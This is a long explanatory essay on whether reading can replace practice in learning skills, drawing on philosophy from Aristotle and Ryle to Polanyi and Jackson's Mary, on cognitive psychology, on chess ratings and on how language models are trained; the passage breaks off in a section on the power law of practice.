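# Can reading replace practice? Books, experience and the learning of skills in people and language models

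## What it would mean for reading to replace practice

People learn skills partly from words and partly by trying. Medical students read anatomy for years and then spend more years treating patients under supervision, and serious chess players own shelves of books and also play thousands of games. Philosophers have long disputed how far words can replace practice, and psychologists, teachers and coaches have had their own versions of the dispute. It has become livelier since language models, computer programs that learn largely from written text, began to do work that people learn on the job. It has also become more confused, because people often mean different things by "reading" and by "replace".

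Swimming is the usual example. Imagine a woman who has read every swimming manual in print and can explain why a body floats and what each limb does in the stroke, but has never been in water above her knees. Almost everybody would expect her to flounder if she stepped off a jetty. The chess coach R. B. Ramesh used much the same example in an interview paraphrased by Exeter Chess Club, saying that someone who watches a champion's ten-hour course every day for a month will know all the theory but will drown when pushed into a pool. The same intuition is behind a joke in the *Philogelos*, an ancient Greek joke book, in which a pedant nearly drowns and swears to stay out of the water until he has learned to swim well. Curculio's *Philogelos II (2)* gives the Greek and a translation.

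Benjamin Franklin took the case more seriously, because it concerned a friend. Oliver Neave's new job often put him on the water, which he dreaded, and he thought he was too old to learn to swim. *BF's Most Generous Letter Finalist*, from the Friends of Franklin, reprints Franklin's reply from a 1769 edition. The reply includes seven facts about floating. For instance, the trunk is lighter than water, and a person who hangs upright with the head leaned far back will keep the face clear, rising an inch with each breath in and sinking an inch with each breath out. Franklin thought that a non-swimmer who fell in and kept to this posture might last until help came. But he would not rely on it, because until Neave had some confidence in the water, "The surprize may put all out of your mind." So he also gave Neave an exercise, which was to wade in up to his chest, turn to face the shore, throw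 an egg into the water in front of him and dive for it with his eyes open. Neave would find that the water pushed him up and that he had to work to get down, and the work would teach him how to use his hands and feet.

The facts about floating were a poor substitute for practice, for use in emergencies, while the egg was meant to get Neave to practise. Books on skills are full of both kinds of writing, and much of what people credit to a book comes from the exercises it got them to do.

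Suppose a learner reads about a skill without attempting it. How well does the learner perform compared with someone who has practised, and what difference does the reading make if the learner then practises? A reader may do badly for at least two reasons. The text may lack something the skill requires, or it may contain everything and the reader may be unable to use it when it is needed. Franklin worried about the second problem. He seems to have thought his seven facts sufficient for anyone calm enough to recall them.

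### Physicians and wheelwrights

Two ancient texts make the case against books, and they differ on where the fault lies. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book X, chapter 9), Aristotle asks how anyone learns to legislate. The sophists, who taught for pay, claimed that a person could legislate by collecting the most reputable laws and choosing among them. Aristotle objects that choosing is the hard part. He adds that even physicians do not seem to be "made by a study of text-books", although medical writers try to describe the treatments and say which sort of patient needs which. He says this is useful to experienced people but "valueless" to the inexperienced.

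Aristotle gives his reason most clearly at the start of the *Metaphysics*, where he writes that a physician cures Callias or Socrates, not man in general. Medical theory is about classes, such as bilious people with burning fevers, and someone who knows what helps the class but does not recognise the individual in front of him will often fail to cure. The *Ethics* has similar examples. Rest and fasting are good for a fever in general but may be bad for a particular patient, and a boxing teacher presumably does not prescribe one style to all his pupils. The novice lacks the ability to see which rule fits the case.

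Aristotle holds in book II of the *Ethics* that people become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, but he also thinks that anyone who wants to master an art must learn its general principles. He says that some people are their own best doctors but could not help anyone else, while those who have the art of medicine know why a treatment works and so can teach it. In politics, he found that the sophists taught without practising, while the politicians practised but failed to make statesmen even of their own sons.

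His claim is therefore narrower than the remark about textbooks suggests on its own. He thinks reading helps people who already have experience but does not make a practitioner of someone who has none. He does not say whether a reader needs a week on the wards or ten years before books become useful. He also concedes that novices who go through such collections "may perhaps become more intelligent in such matters", which is compatible with their learning faster once they start to practise.

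The wheelwright in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese Daoism, has a more radical complaint. *What is the Wheelwright Bian Story About?* (De Reu and Hong, 2019) gives the story in full. Duke Huan is reading while Bian chips at a wheel. When the duke says his book contains the words of dead sages, Bian replies that he is reading "the dregs of the men of old". The duke tells him to explain himself or die. Bian says that if he chips too slowly the chisel slides and does not grip, and if he chips too fast it jams in the wood. He feels the right speed in his hand, and "the mouth cannot put it into words". He cannot explain it to his son, and his son cannot learn it from him, so he is still making wheels at seventy.

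Aristotle's novice has a good book but cannot apply it. On Bian's account, the book never contained what was worth knowing, and talking face to face would not have helped. But Bian never says whether his son could find the right speed by himself at the bench, or whether hearing "not slow, not fast" would help him find it sooner. That advice is vague, but it does tell a beginner that there are two ways to go wrong and what each one feels like.

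The story may not be about craft, though most interpreters read it as a parable about skill that words cannot convey. De Reu and Hong point out that eight of the twenty places where the *Zhuangzi* uses the word for books are in the chapter that contains this story, and that the books in question are political writings which rulers consulted for guidance. They read the chapter as a polemic against ruling by such guidance, with Bian supplying the argument that what matters in ruling cannot be written down. If they are right, the wheel is an analogy, and the chapter's composer assumes that words cannot convey skill, which a reader interested in skill would want to see shown. Their reading also makes sense of Bian's odd question about whether the sages are alive. A living sage could not have stated the essential either, but he could have told the duke that he was looking in the wrong place. A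 father at the next bench has the same advantage over a manual, since he can watch his son use the chisel and correct him.

Aristotle and the *Zhuangzi* offer two hypotheses, that readers lack the judgement to apply what they read and that writers cannot write down what they know. Neither text reports a test, and each hypothesis could be true of some skills but not others.

### What counts as text

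Aristotle groups together two kinds of document in this passage. A medical textbook contains rules and reasons, while a collection of laws contains what lawmakers actually made, with or without an explanation. The word "text" covers both, and much of the disagreement about learning from text comes from shifting between the two meanings.

Explanatory text states rules, reasons or advice, as in a manual, a recipe or a chapter on chess endgames. A record of practice is a written trace of what other people did, such as the moves of a chess game, a surgeon's operating notes or the source code of a finished program. Own practice consists of the learner's own attempts with feedback, meaning information about how they turned out, such as a jammed chisel, a checkmate by the opponent or a teacher's wince.

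Bian's complaint is strongest against explanatory text, because a master who cannot say how he does something cannot write a manual about it. He may still leave a record of what he did. Even if a chess grandmaster does not know why a move felt right, anyone can write the move down, and a student who studies enough of these games might pick up regularities that the grandmaster never put into words.

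How much a record preserves depends on the skill. The score of a chess game includes every move but nothing the players considered and rejected. A written log of Bian's chisel strokes would omit the pressure of the hand, which is most of what his son needs. This is a weakness in Ramesh's comparison of chess with swimming, because nobody can write down a swim as completely as a game of chess.

A record also gives a reader different feedback than their own practice would. It shows what an expert did and perhaps what resulted, but not what the reader's own mistakes would have led to.

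Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, the facts a person can state, from procedural knowledge, the routines a person can carry out. The woman on the jetty has plenty of declarative knowledge but lacks the procedural kind, while Bian can carry out his routine but cannot state it. The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi drew related distinctions in the twentieth century, Ryle between knowing how and knowing that, and Polanyi between what people know and what they can tell. These distinctions alone do not settle whether a learner can get from facts to routine, or how many attempts it takes.

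### What counts as replacing

In the strictest sense, reading would replace practice if people who had only read performed as well on their first try as people who had practised until more practice was no longer worthwhile. Hardly anyone claims this about swimming. Weaker claims are more plausible, and they need separate measures. First-attempt skill is how well someone who has read but not practised performs on the first try. Head start is the amount of practice that reading saves, measured in hours or attempts. Highest level reached is the best performance that a way of learning leads to, however long it takes.

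Reading can reduce the practice someone needs without improving their first attempt or their final level. Suppose Mira and Tom both want to learn touch typing. Mira first spends three hours with a manual on which finger belongs to which key, while Tom starts typing straight away. On their first test, Mira is no faster than Tom, at six words a minute, because she has to think about every finger. She reaches 40 words a minute after 20 hours at the keyboard, and Tom after 35. Two years later, both have levelled off at 75.

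The manual did not improve Mira's first attempt or her highest level, but it saved her 15 hours of practice, or 12 after subtracting the time she spent reading. An employer who tests her on the first morning will conclude that manuals are useless, while a typing school that pays for keyboard time will think this one a bargain. Both have the facts right but are measuring different effects. If Tom, learning without the manual, had settled into typing with four fingers and never got past 50 words per minute, reading would also have made a difference to the highest level. A study that stopped after the first test would then have missed both the time saved and the higher final speed.

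The size of a head start also depends on the skill level at which one measures it. Mira is 15 hours ahead at 40 words a minute, but at 70 the gap might have disappeared. A claim that reading "saves practice" is incomplete unless it states the skill level.

### Ratings and language models

Most skills have no agreed unit in which to express such differences. Chess has one, the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who devised it for the United States Chess Federation. A rating is a number that the organisers compute from a player's results. The difference between two players' ratings, D, gives the expected score E of the player who is ahead, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

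E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the ratings are equal, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is ½. If one player leads by 400 rating points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points, in any mix of wins and draws. A 200-point lead gives an E of about 0.76, and an 800-point lead gives about 0.99.

After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 10, a player rated 400 points above their opponent gains about 0.9 points for a win and loses about 9.1 for a loss. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses printed tables instead, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. At a 400-point lead, the figures in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point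 rule* imply an expected score of 92%, compared with about 91% from the formula.

Ratings have limits as a measure of learning. The scale is arbitrary (FIDE, 2023), and a rating has meaning only among players who compete in the same pool, so 1800 on a website is not equivalent to 1800 in federation chess. A rating also takes time to settle. By FIDE's older estimate, it turns over in about 30 games when K, the factor that sets how much each game can change a rating, is 25, and in about 75 games when K is 10. A beginner who studies books and then plays 30 games has also had 30 games of practice. Ratings are therefore a good way to show a head start or a highest level, but a poor measure of first-attempt skill.

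A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict text. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of writing through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The writing includes both explanatory text, such as chess manuals, and records of practice, such as records of chess games. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into a system that follows instructions and solves tasks. They train it on examples of good answers and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempt, and the training makes actions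 that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning is the model's own practice, since it involves both attempts and feedback. Researchers disagree about how far pretraining also resembles practice. If a model plays games or programs well after both stages, that is weak evidence about what reading alone can do, unless someone also tested the model before post-training began.

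## Philosophical arguments about whether skill can be put into words

Aristotle's novice has a good medical book but cannot tell which of its rules fits his patient. In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle built a general argument on much the same difficulty. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that doing something intelligently means first thinking of the right rule and then carrying it out. If this were true, a book containing all the rules of a skill would contain everything a skilled person knows, and the reader would only have to remember it.

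Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand. According to Ryle, the opponent might still play stupidly. He would be unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needed it, and if he happened to think of it, he might not see that it fitted the position, or how to follow it.

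The best-known version of the argument is in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argues, roughly, that if someone has been given advice but doesn't know when to use it, further advice about when is not enough, because he would have to apply that advice too.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks of a suitable rule, and does that thinking intelligently.
2. Thinking of a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to dive in after a drowning swimmer might find himself recalling a recipe.
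3. So, by step 1, his thinking of the rule is intelligent only if he first thinks, intelligently, of a rule for choosing rules.
4. That thinking needs a rule as well, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of thoughts before acting, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so step 1 is false.

The same problem arises once the rule has come to mind. A rule is general and cannot describe every detail of a case, so the person has to see how it applies, and a further rule about how to apply it would be general too. Ryle took another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this as another premise but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could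 keep adding statements forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the regress in terms of instruction manuals. To follow one, a reader has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that knowledge consisted of more instructions, the reader would need instructions for following those. A reader must therefore bring to a book some ability that did not come from instructions. The argument does not establish how much, and someone who can already use a screwdriver may need only the manual.

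The argument depends on step 1, which is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Carl Ginet challenged it in 1975 with the example of a person leaving a room. She turns the doorknob and pushes, using her knowledge that this will open the door, without first putting that knowledge into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a similar example of a driver who brakes because she knows that the light ahead is red, without setting out to think about the light. If people can act on what they know without a separate act of thinking about it, the series in steps 3 and 4 never starts.

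Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show no more than this, although in 1946 he announced that he would prove that knowing how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that. Ginet's door example is compatible with the view that skill consists of knowing facts, provided that a skilled person need not consult those facts. The idea that skilled people do consult them is what makes a book look like a good substitute for skill.

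Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 without step 1. He pointed out that someone can apply the right or wrong maxim without having decided to think about maxims, and that this too can be clever or foolish. Defenders of the factual view answer that such a choice may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. That reply may save their theory, but the chess player who knows forty maxims still lacks the knack for picking the one he needs.

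Ryle's player is imaginary, and the example covers only a first attempt, so it leaves open whether he would improve faster than someone who had heard no maxims. Ryle thought rules were useful in teaching. He called them "banisters for toddlers" and said they belong in manuals for novices, who also need exercises, criticism and examples. He added that practice comes before theory, because anglers had to fish skilfully before Izaak Walton could write down how they did it: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." This is true of angling as a whole, but a person can now read Walton's book before ever fishing.

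### Knowing a way to do it

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for half a century. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001, in a paper called *Knowing How*, and part of their case was grammatical. Someone who knows where the piano is knows the answer to a question, and so does someone who knows what to do in an emergency. Knowing how to swim ought then to be knowing the answer to a question as well, which Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, gives as "How could you swim?" Their definition comes to this:

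A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it.

One way is enough, so a cook with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

The definition seems too broad. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right, and the pupil believes her. By the definition, the pupil now knows how to swim, but she would drown if someone threw her in. Stanley and Williamson anticipated this objection and added the condition that the pupil must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

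A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose a man looks in a shop mirror and sees somebody whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning, and he looks round for help. When he realises that he is the man in the mirror, he behaves very differently, though on many accounts the fact he believes has not changed. Similarly, according to Stanley and Williamson, the pupil and the swimmer know the same fact about a way of swimming, but only the swimmer thinks of it practically.

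Critics have attacked both parts of this account. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, "Marie knows to swim", which suggests that the "how" in "knows how to swim" is an accident of English. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick reports Alva Noë's objection that the drowning pupil is a counterexample, and that Stanley and Williamson need an independent reason to say that she and the swimmer know the same fact. Glick thinks the argument from grammar would be such a reason, if it works. His own worry is about what "practical" means. A man using a hammer can think "it works like *this*", and a bystander cannot think quite the same thought. But the man can think it only because he has learned to use the hammer. His skill may only make the thought available, whereas Stanley and Williamson need the thought to be part of the skill itself.

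Glick also argues that the feeling of one's limbs moving cannot be what makes the thought practical, because knowing how to solve a puzzle involves no movement, and people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are have still learned bodily actions. A memory of what the action feels like cannot be what makes it practical either, because someone who learned to wiggle his ears years ago may have forgotten the feeling and still know how.

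Whichever side of this dispute is right, people still have to get into the water to learn to swim. Stanley and Williamson's theory treats know-how as a kind of factual knowledge, but it leaves open how a person acquires the practical grasp, so it doesn't show that books can teach a skill. Carlotta Pavese, who defends a related theory, compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations the machine can carry out. On her account, a person thinks of a task practically if she represents it through instructions she can execute.

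Her comparison suggests that reading should be enough when the learner can already do each step. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light bulbs, looks up how to change one in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs* and can then do it on his first try. Philosophers use the case to argue about luck, because the rest of the guide is wrong and he happened to open it at an accurate page. He can follow the instructions because they break the job down into reaching, gripping and twisting, which he could already do. A swimming manual is not enough for the woman on the jetty because it includes steps she cannot yet do, such as breathing out under water while the arms move.

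Philosophers who think know-how is knowledge of facts have therefore had to accept that telling someone a fact does not always pass on the knowledge. In Ted Poston's example, if Mark tells John that Turin is in northern Italy and John believes him, John knows it, but if Mark tells John how he could swim, John still does not know how to swim. One reply compares John to a juror in a murder trial. An eyewitness knows who did it in a way that the prosecutor's words cannot give the jury, but what the eyewitness knows is still a fact.

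Stanley and Williamson's *Skill* (2017) defines skill as a disposition to acquire the knowledge that guides an action at the time of acting. A good conversationalist, for example, knows at one moment that she should speak and at another that she should stop. A batsman in cricket may face a ball travelling at 160 km an hour, and good batsmen predict its path partly from the bowler's arm before he lets go. A coach can advise in print that batsmen should watch the arm, but no author could have written down what a particular bowler's arm is about to do. Stanley and Williamson add that someone with only a general formula would still have to work out how to apply it to a particular target in a particular wind. They defend the view that Ryle attacked, but their account is close to Aristotle's remark that the physician cures Callias and not man in general.

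A patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed parts of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. He still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Opponents of the factual view cite him to show that practice can build a skill without adding to what a person can state. Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied that H.M. had to be told again what the task was at the start of each trial before he could do it.

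Part of the disagreement may be about the phrase "know how". Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, discusses Pat, an imaginary ski instructor who has taught complex stunts for years, including to students who competed in the Olympics, but has never been able to do them himself. In a survey by John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright, 81% of respondents said that Pat knows how to do the stunts. Ellen Fridland, however, finds it obvious that a gymnastics coach in the same position does not know how. Farkas concludes that ordinary usage is too unstable to settle the matter, and proposes to study a narrower notion, the ability to succeed reliably in an action, developed and refined through reflection. Pat lacks this ability and would fail a test of first-attempt skill, but his explanations are still useful, at least to students who ski every day while he watches.

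A few philosophers instead treat knowing that as a kind of knowing how. Ryle began this line of thought in 1946. He described someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. He thought we would say that this person no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Piccinini and Hetherington (2024) develop the idea with neuroscience in *Knowing that as knowing how*. On their account, to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, store traces of it and use it to guide action when needed.

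On this view, someone who has read a manual closely has already acquired abilities, such as answering questions and drawing conclusions, and the gap between reading and doing is a gap between two sets of abilities. This is an attractive description of a well-read beginner, but Piccinini and Hetherington confine their argument to the basic knowledge of the surroundings that most animals have, and leave scientific theories for later work. Their account does not yet cover most of what people learn from books.

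### Polanyi's bicycle

The wheelwright Bian said that he could not put his knack into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this idea its modern name, tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully state. He summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he observed that swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping more air than usual in their lungs, and that most of them don't know they do it. His more famous example is riding a bicycle.

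When a cyclist starts to fall to the right, he turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve to the right, and the curve tends to throw him outwards, to the left, which offsets the fall. Physics gives the size of the curve. Let the bicycle and rider have mass m, with their centre of mass a distance h from the ground, measured along the leaning bicycle, and let the lean from upright be θ. Gravity tips them over with a turning effect of m × g × h × sin θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². On a curve of radius r at speed v, the outward effect that rights them is (m × v² / r) × h × cos θ. If the two are equal the lean stays constant. The mass and the height cancel, which leaves

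r = v² / (g × tan θ)

If a rider travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) leans by 5 degrees, g × tan θ is about 9.81 × 0.0875, or 0.86, so r is 25 / 0.86, or about 29 metres. At 2.5 m/s, r is 6.25 / 0.86, or about 7 metres. For the same lean, a rider at half the speed must steer along a curve four times as tight, which is one reason slow cyclists wobble.

Suppose a beginner has learned all this by heart and pushes off. She does not know that she is leaning by 5 degrees or moving at 2.5 m/s, and she has no feel for how far to turn the bars to get a curve of 7 metres. If we ignore steering and treat the bicycle as a weight balanced on a pole a metre high, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 4 degrees in about 0.4 seconds, and it grows faster after that. Her lean would have changed by the time she worked out how far to turn the bars, so she would have to calculate again.

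The formula is also incomplete. It gives the curve that holds a lean steady, but a falling rider has to steer more tightly than that to come upright, and then straighten out. It doesn't cover how a turn begins either. To go right, a rider first steers slightly left, which tips the bicycle to the right. Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker and aeroplane pioneer, asked dozens of cyclists how they turned, and none of them described it correctly at first.

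People use Polanyi's example of cycling to support at least three claims: that nobody can state the rule for staying upright, that nobody can use it at riding speed, and that nobody needs it. The first claim is false. Polanyi stated a good part of the rule himself, and engineers who build riderless bicycles have had to state enough of it to keep a machine upright. Riders cannot state it because they have not studied it.

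People on Earth cannot follow the rule at riding speed. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how physicists learn to build lasers, has pointed out that this is because we are too slow, and that a cyclist might manage it in very weak gravity. At a hundredth of Earth's gravity, the lean that took 0.4 seconds to double would take about 4 seconds, which is long enough to glance at a dial and a table. A computer with a lean sensor is fast enough to follow the rule in Earth's gravity.

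Children ride bicycles without knowing Polanyi's rule, so clearly nobody needs it to ride. Words could still help them, though. Many beginners steer away from the side they are falling to, and "Steer towards the side you are falling to" is short enough to remember on a moving bicycle. Polanyi's example doesn't show whether hearing this advice would give beginners a head start, such as an hour less of falling off.

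Cycling is thus an example of knowledge that someone could write down but that a person cannot use in written form. Research could eventually supply a missing rule, but a reader who cannot apply a rule fast enough needs practice, however good the book. Even if a piece of knowledge is tacit, a student or a language model might be able to learn it from records of practice.

Polanyi called the rules of an art maxims, and thought they could guide only people who could fit them into a practical knowledge of the art. Aristotle took the same view of medical textbooks, which he thought were useful to the experienced. Ryle's comparison of rules to banisters for toddlers seems to suggest the opposite, that rules are for beginners.

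### The Dreyfus brothers' stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, developed a theory of the role rules play at each of five stages of learning a skill. They first presented it in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and gave the standard version in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Learning to drive is one of their main examples.

The novice driver follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as shifting into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner has enough experience to use cues that no one defined for him, such as the sound of a straining engine. The competent driver has learned too many rules and cues to attend to them all, so he picks a goal, such as getting to the airport quickly, and ignores whatever does not matter to it. He also begins to take the results personally, because he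 chose the plan. The proficient driver sees at once that he is entering a wet bend too fast but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while the expert eases off without deciding to.

On this account, explanatory text matters most at the start, and learners then depend more and more on their own cases. The model also suggests how Ryle and Aristotle could both be right. A rule helps a beginner if it is about things the beginner can already recognise. The novice's rule about gears refers to a needle on a dial, which anybody can read. Aristotle's medical rules refer to kinds of patient that only a physician who has seen many patients can recognise.

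The Dreyfuses supported their claim about experts with a chess experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own. The brothers inferred that he was recognising good moves rather than working them out.

The experiment is suggestive, but it involved one player, and the games were so fast that they left little room for calculation even without the task of adding numbers. In a tournament game, masters often think for many minutes about one move. The Dreyfuses allowed for this by saying that experts with time to spare critically examine their intuitions instead of calculating from principles. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, thinks this still underrates thought, and argues that experts can perform well while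 paying conscious attention to what they are doing. Evidence about choking counts against her view. Some psychologists think anxious performers choke because they attend to movements that would go better without attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes an intermediate position, from Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and colleagues, that skilled action combines automatic and deliberate control.

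The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, among others, have made a more basic objection, that the Dreyfuses described a typical route without showing that learners pass through five distinct stages. Some learners, such as children learning to walk or speak, never start from rules. And if text were useful only to beginners, it would be hard to explain why surgeons keep reading journals. The stages work better as a description of how a learner's use of rules often changes than as a law about when reading stops being useful.

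### Mary in the black-and-white room

In 1982 Frank Jackson described an extreme imaginary case of learning from books, which he discussed again in 1986. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, including everything that happens in people when they see red. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she then learns what it is like to see red and that, since she already knew all the physical facts, some facts are not physical.

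Jackson was arguing about whether the world is entirely physical, and he later gave up his conclusion. His story bears on skill because of a reply by Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis. They argued that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact when she leaves the room. She can now recognise red by looking, imagine it, and remember the experience. On their view, she already had all the information and lacked only the know-how, so the argument gives no reason to believe in non-physical facts.

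The reply relies on Ryle's distinction. If Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of a fact, then Mary does learn a fact, which threatens the reply. Cath (2008) argues in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism* that a version of the reply can still work. It might if Mary gains a new, practical grasp of something she already knew.

Other critics doubt that the abilities match what she learns. Earl Conee imagined someone with no visual imagination who stares at something red. While looking, this person surely knows what seeing red is like, but cannot call it up afterwards. Michael Tye similarly argued that a person looking at one exact shade of red knows what that shade is like, but an hour later may be unable to pick it out from similar shades.

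If Lewis and Nemirow are right, at least some abilities do not come from reading, however much a person reads. That is a stronger conclusion than Ryle drew from the chess player, because Mary has no trouble applying what she knows. The abilities are narrow, though. Before leaving the room, Mary could pass any written examination on colour, use an instrument to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, and design a good set of traffic lights, but she could not recognise red by sight or picture it.

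Mary's story also does not show that practice is necessary. She looks at a tomato once, with no trial and error. She lacked a kind of input, and lacking input does not imply lacking practice, or the reverse. Lewis added that experience is the only practical way for her to learn what red looks like, but probably not the only possible one, since a sufficiently precise brain operation might make the same change in her. Her black-and-white room would not hinder her in learning a skill whose materials all fit inside it. She could have become a chess grandmaster there, since a chess set is black and white, although the story does not show whether she could have done so without playing.

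## How instruction turns into skill, and experiments comparing study with practice

The Dreyfus brothers described how a learner's use of rules changes with experience. Psychologists already had a similar account, and some later explained what happens between reading a rule and no longer needing it. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who studied pilots' skills, proposed three stages of learning in 1964, and he and Michael Posner described them in a 1967 textbook.

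In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often by repeating instructions under their breath. Mira, the imaginary typist with the manual, is in this stage when she mutters that F belongs to the left forefinger. In the associative stage, she finds and corrects her misunderstandings, and the muttering stops. In the autonomous stage, she can type while thinking about something else, and she may keep getting slightly faster for years.

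Fitts described these changes without explaining them. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982), a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a mechanism that he had written as a computer program called ACT. The program contains two sorts of knowledge, facts, such as 4 + 8 = 12, and if–then rules called productions. A production for adding up a column of figures is roughly "if there is another digit below this one, add it to the running total". Only productions cause behaviour, and they operate on the facts.

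On this theory, a beginner learns only facts about a skill. This raises Ryle's difficulty, since someone can know facts without being able to apply them. Anderson answered that the learner already has general routines, such as going through a list or looking for something that fits a description, and that these can take the new facts as input. Ryle's regress then stops, because the learner can run these routines without looking up how.

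He tried out the idea on three high-school students learning geometry proofs. Their textbook covered the layout of a proof on a single page, which had one finished proof, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, and a box listing the kinds of reason a proof may use: given facts, definitions, postulates and theorems already proved. The page had no instructions on what to do first. Immediately after reading it, all three could fill in the missing reasons in a new proof with some success, which they could not do before. Two of them turned back to the list as they began.

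All three had also misunderstood what it takes for a rule to justify a statement. Two thought it was enough for the rule's conclusion to look like the statement, and did not check whether the rule's conditions held. This caused no mistakes on the second line of the proof but did on later lines, and each student needed extra teaching. With three students and no comparison group, this is thin evidence, but it suggests that one page of text can give students some skill on their first attempt where they had none before. The students got stuck where the page relied on an ability they did not have.

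### Compiling facts into routines

Working from instructions is slow because the learner has to keep them in mind while acting on them. One student had just read the side-angle-side rule, which says that two triangles match exactly if two sides and the angle between them match. The first time he needed it, he talked to himself at length, reread the rule, lost his place, reread it again, and identified the sides and the angle one at a time. A few problems later, he guessed from the figure straight away that he needed this rule.

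Anderson called this change knowledge compilation and illustrated it with a telephone number. Suppose a woman often rings Mary, whose number is 432-2815. At first she recalls the number and applies two general rules: dial the first digit, then dial whichever digit comes after the one just dialled. A process he called composition merges rules that she uses one after the other into a single rule that dials two digits. Another, proceduralization, makes the digits part of the rule, so she no longer has to recall them. After enough calls she has one rule: if the goal is to ring Mary, dial 432-2815. This rule is quick and leaves her attention free, but it doesn't help her ring anyone else.

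If each use merged every neighbouring pair of steps, a routine of 16 steps would shrink to a single step after four uses. People take longer. Anderson allowed for merging to sometimes fail, and he thought the capacity of working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once, limits how large a rule can grow.

Some people can dial a phone number that they can no longer recite. Much like the wheelwright Bian, they cannot put their skill into words, yet they learned it from seven digits that anyone could have written down. So if an expert cannot state what he knows, that is weak evidence that nobody could have told it to him.

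On this account, a reader who never tries the skill can do whatever their existing routines allow, slowly and with mistakes. Rereading will not make them quicker, since only using the facts compiles them into productions. An earlier version of the program could convert a description of a routine directly into productions. Donald Norman and other critics objected that this was too powerful to be human, because people would then acquire a new routine by memorising it, and Anderson removed the ability. He also saw a benefit in the slower route. If an adult told a gullible child that anything he wants has already happened, and this went straight into the child's routines, he would stop trying to get things. If he stores it as a fact instead, he can test it and find that it is false.

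The theory's claim that every skill begins with facts the learner can state is less convincing. Children learn to speak without hearing any grammar explained, and H.M., the patient who could not form new memories, got better at tracing a star in a mirror. Stanley and Krakauer reply that he needed the instructions again each time, but that explains how he started a trial, not why he improved. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) gave examples a larger role in the theory. In their version, a learner often begins by copying the solution to a similar problem, from a book or from memory, then develops general rules with practice and stops consulting the example.

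### The shape of improvement

Most people who practise a task get faster quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1959 Edward Crossman reported that factory workers making cigars were still speeding up after years on the job and millions of cigars. For decades psychologists summarised such results with the power law of practice:

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b)

T(N) is the time the learner takes on attempt number N, T(1) is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how fast the time falls. If T(1) is 60 seconds and b is 0.3, the tenth attempt takes 30 seconds, the hundredth takes 15, and each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about 19%.

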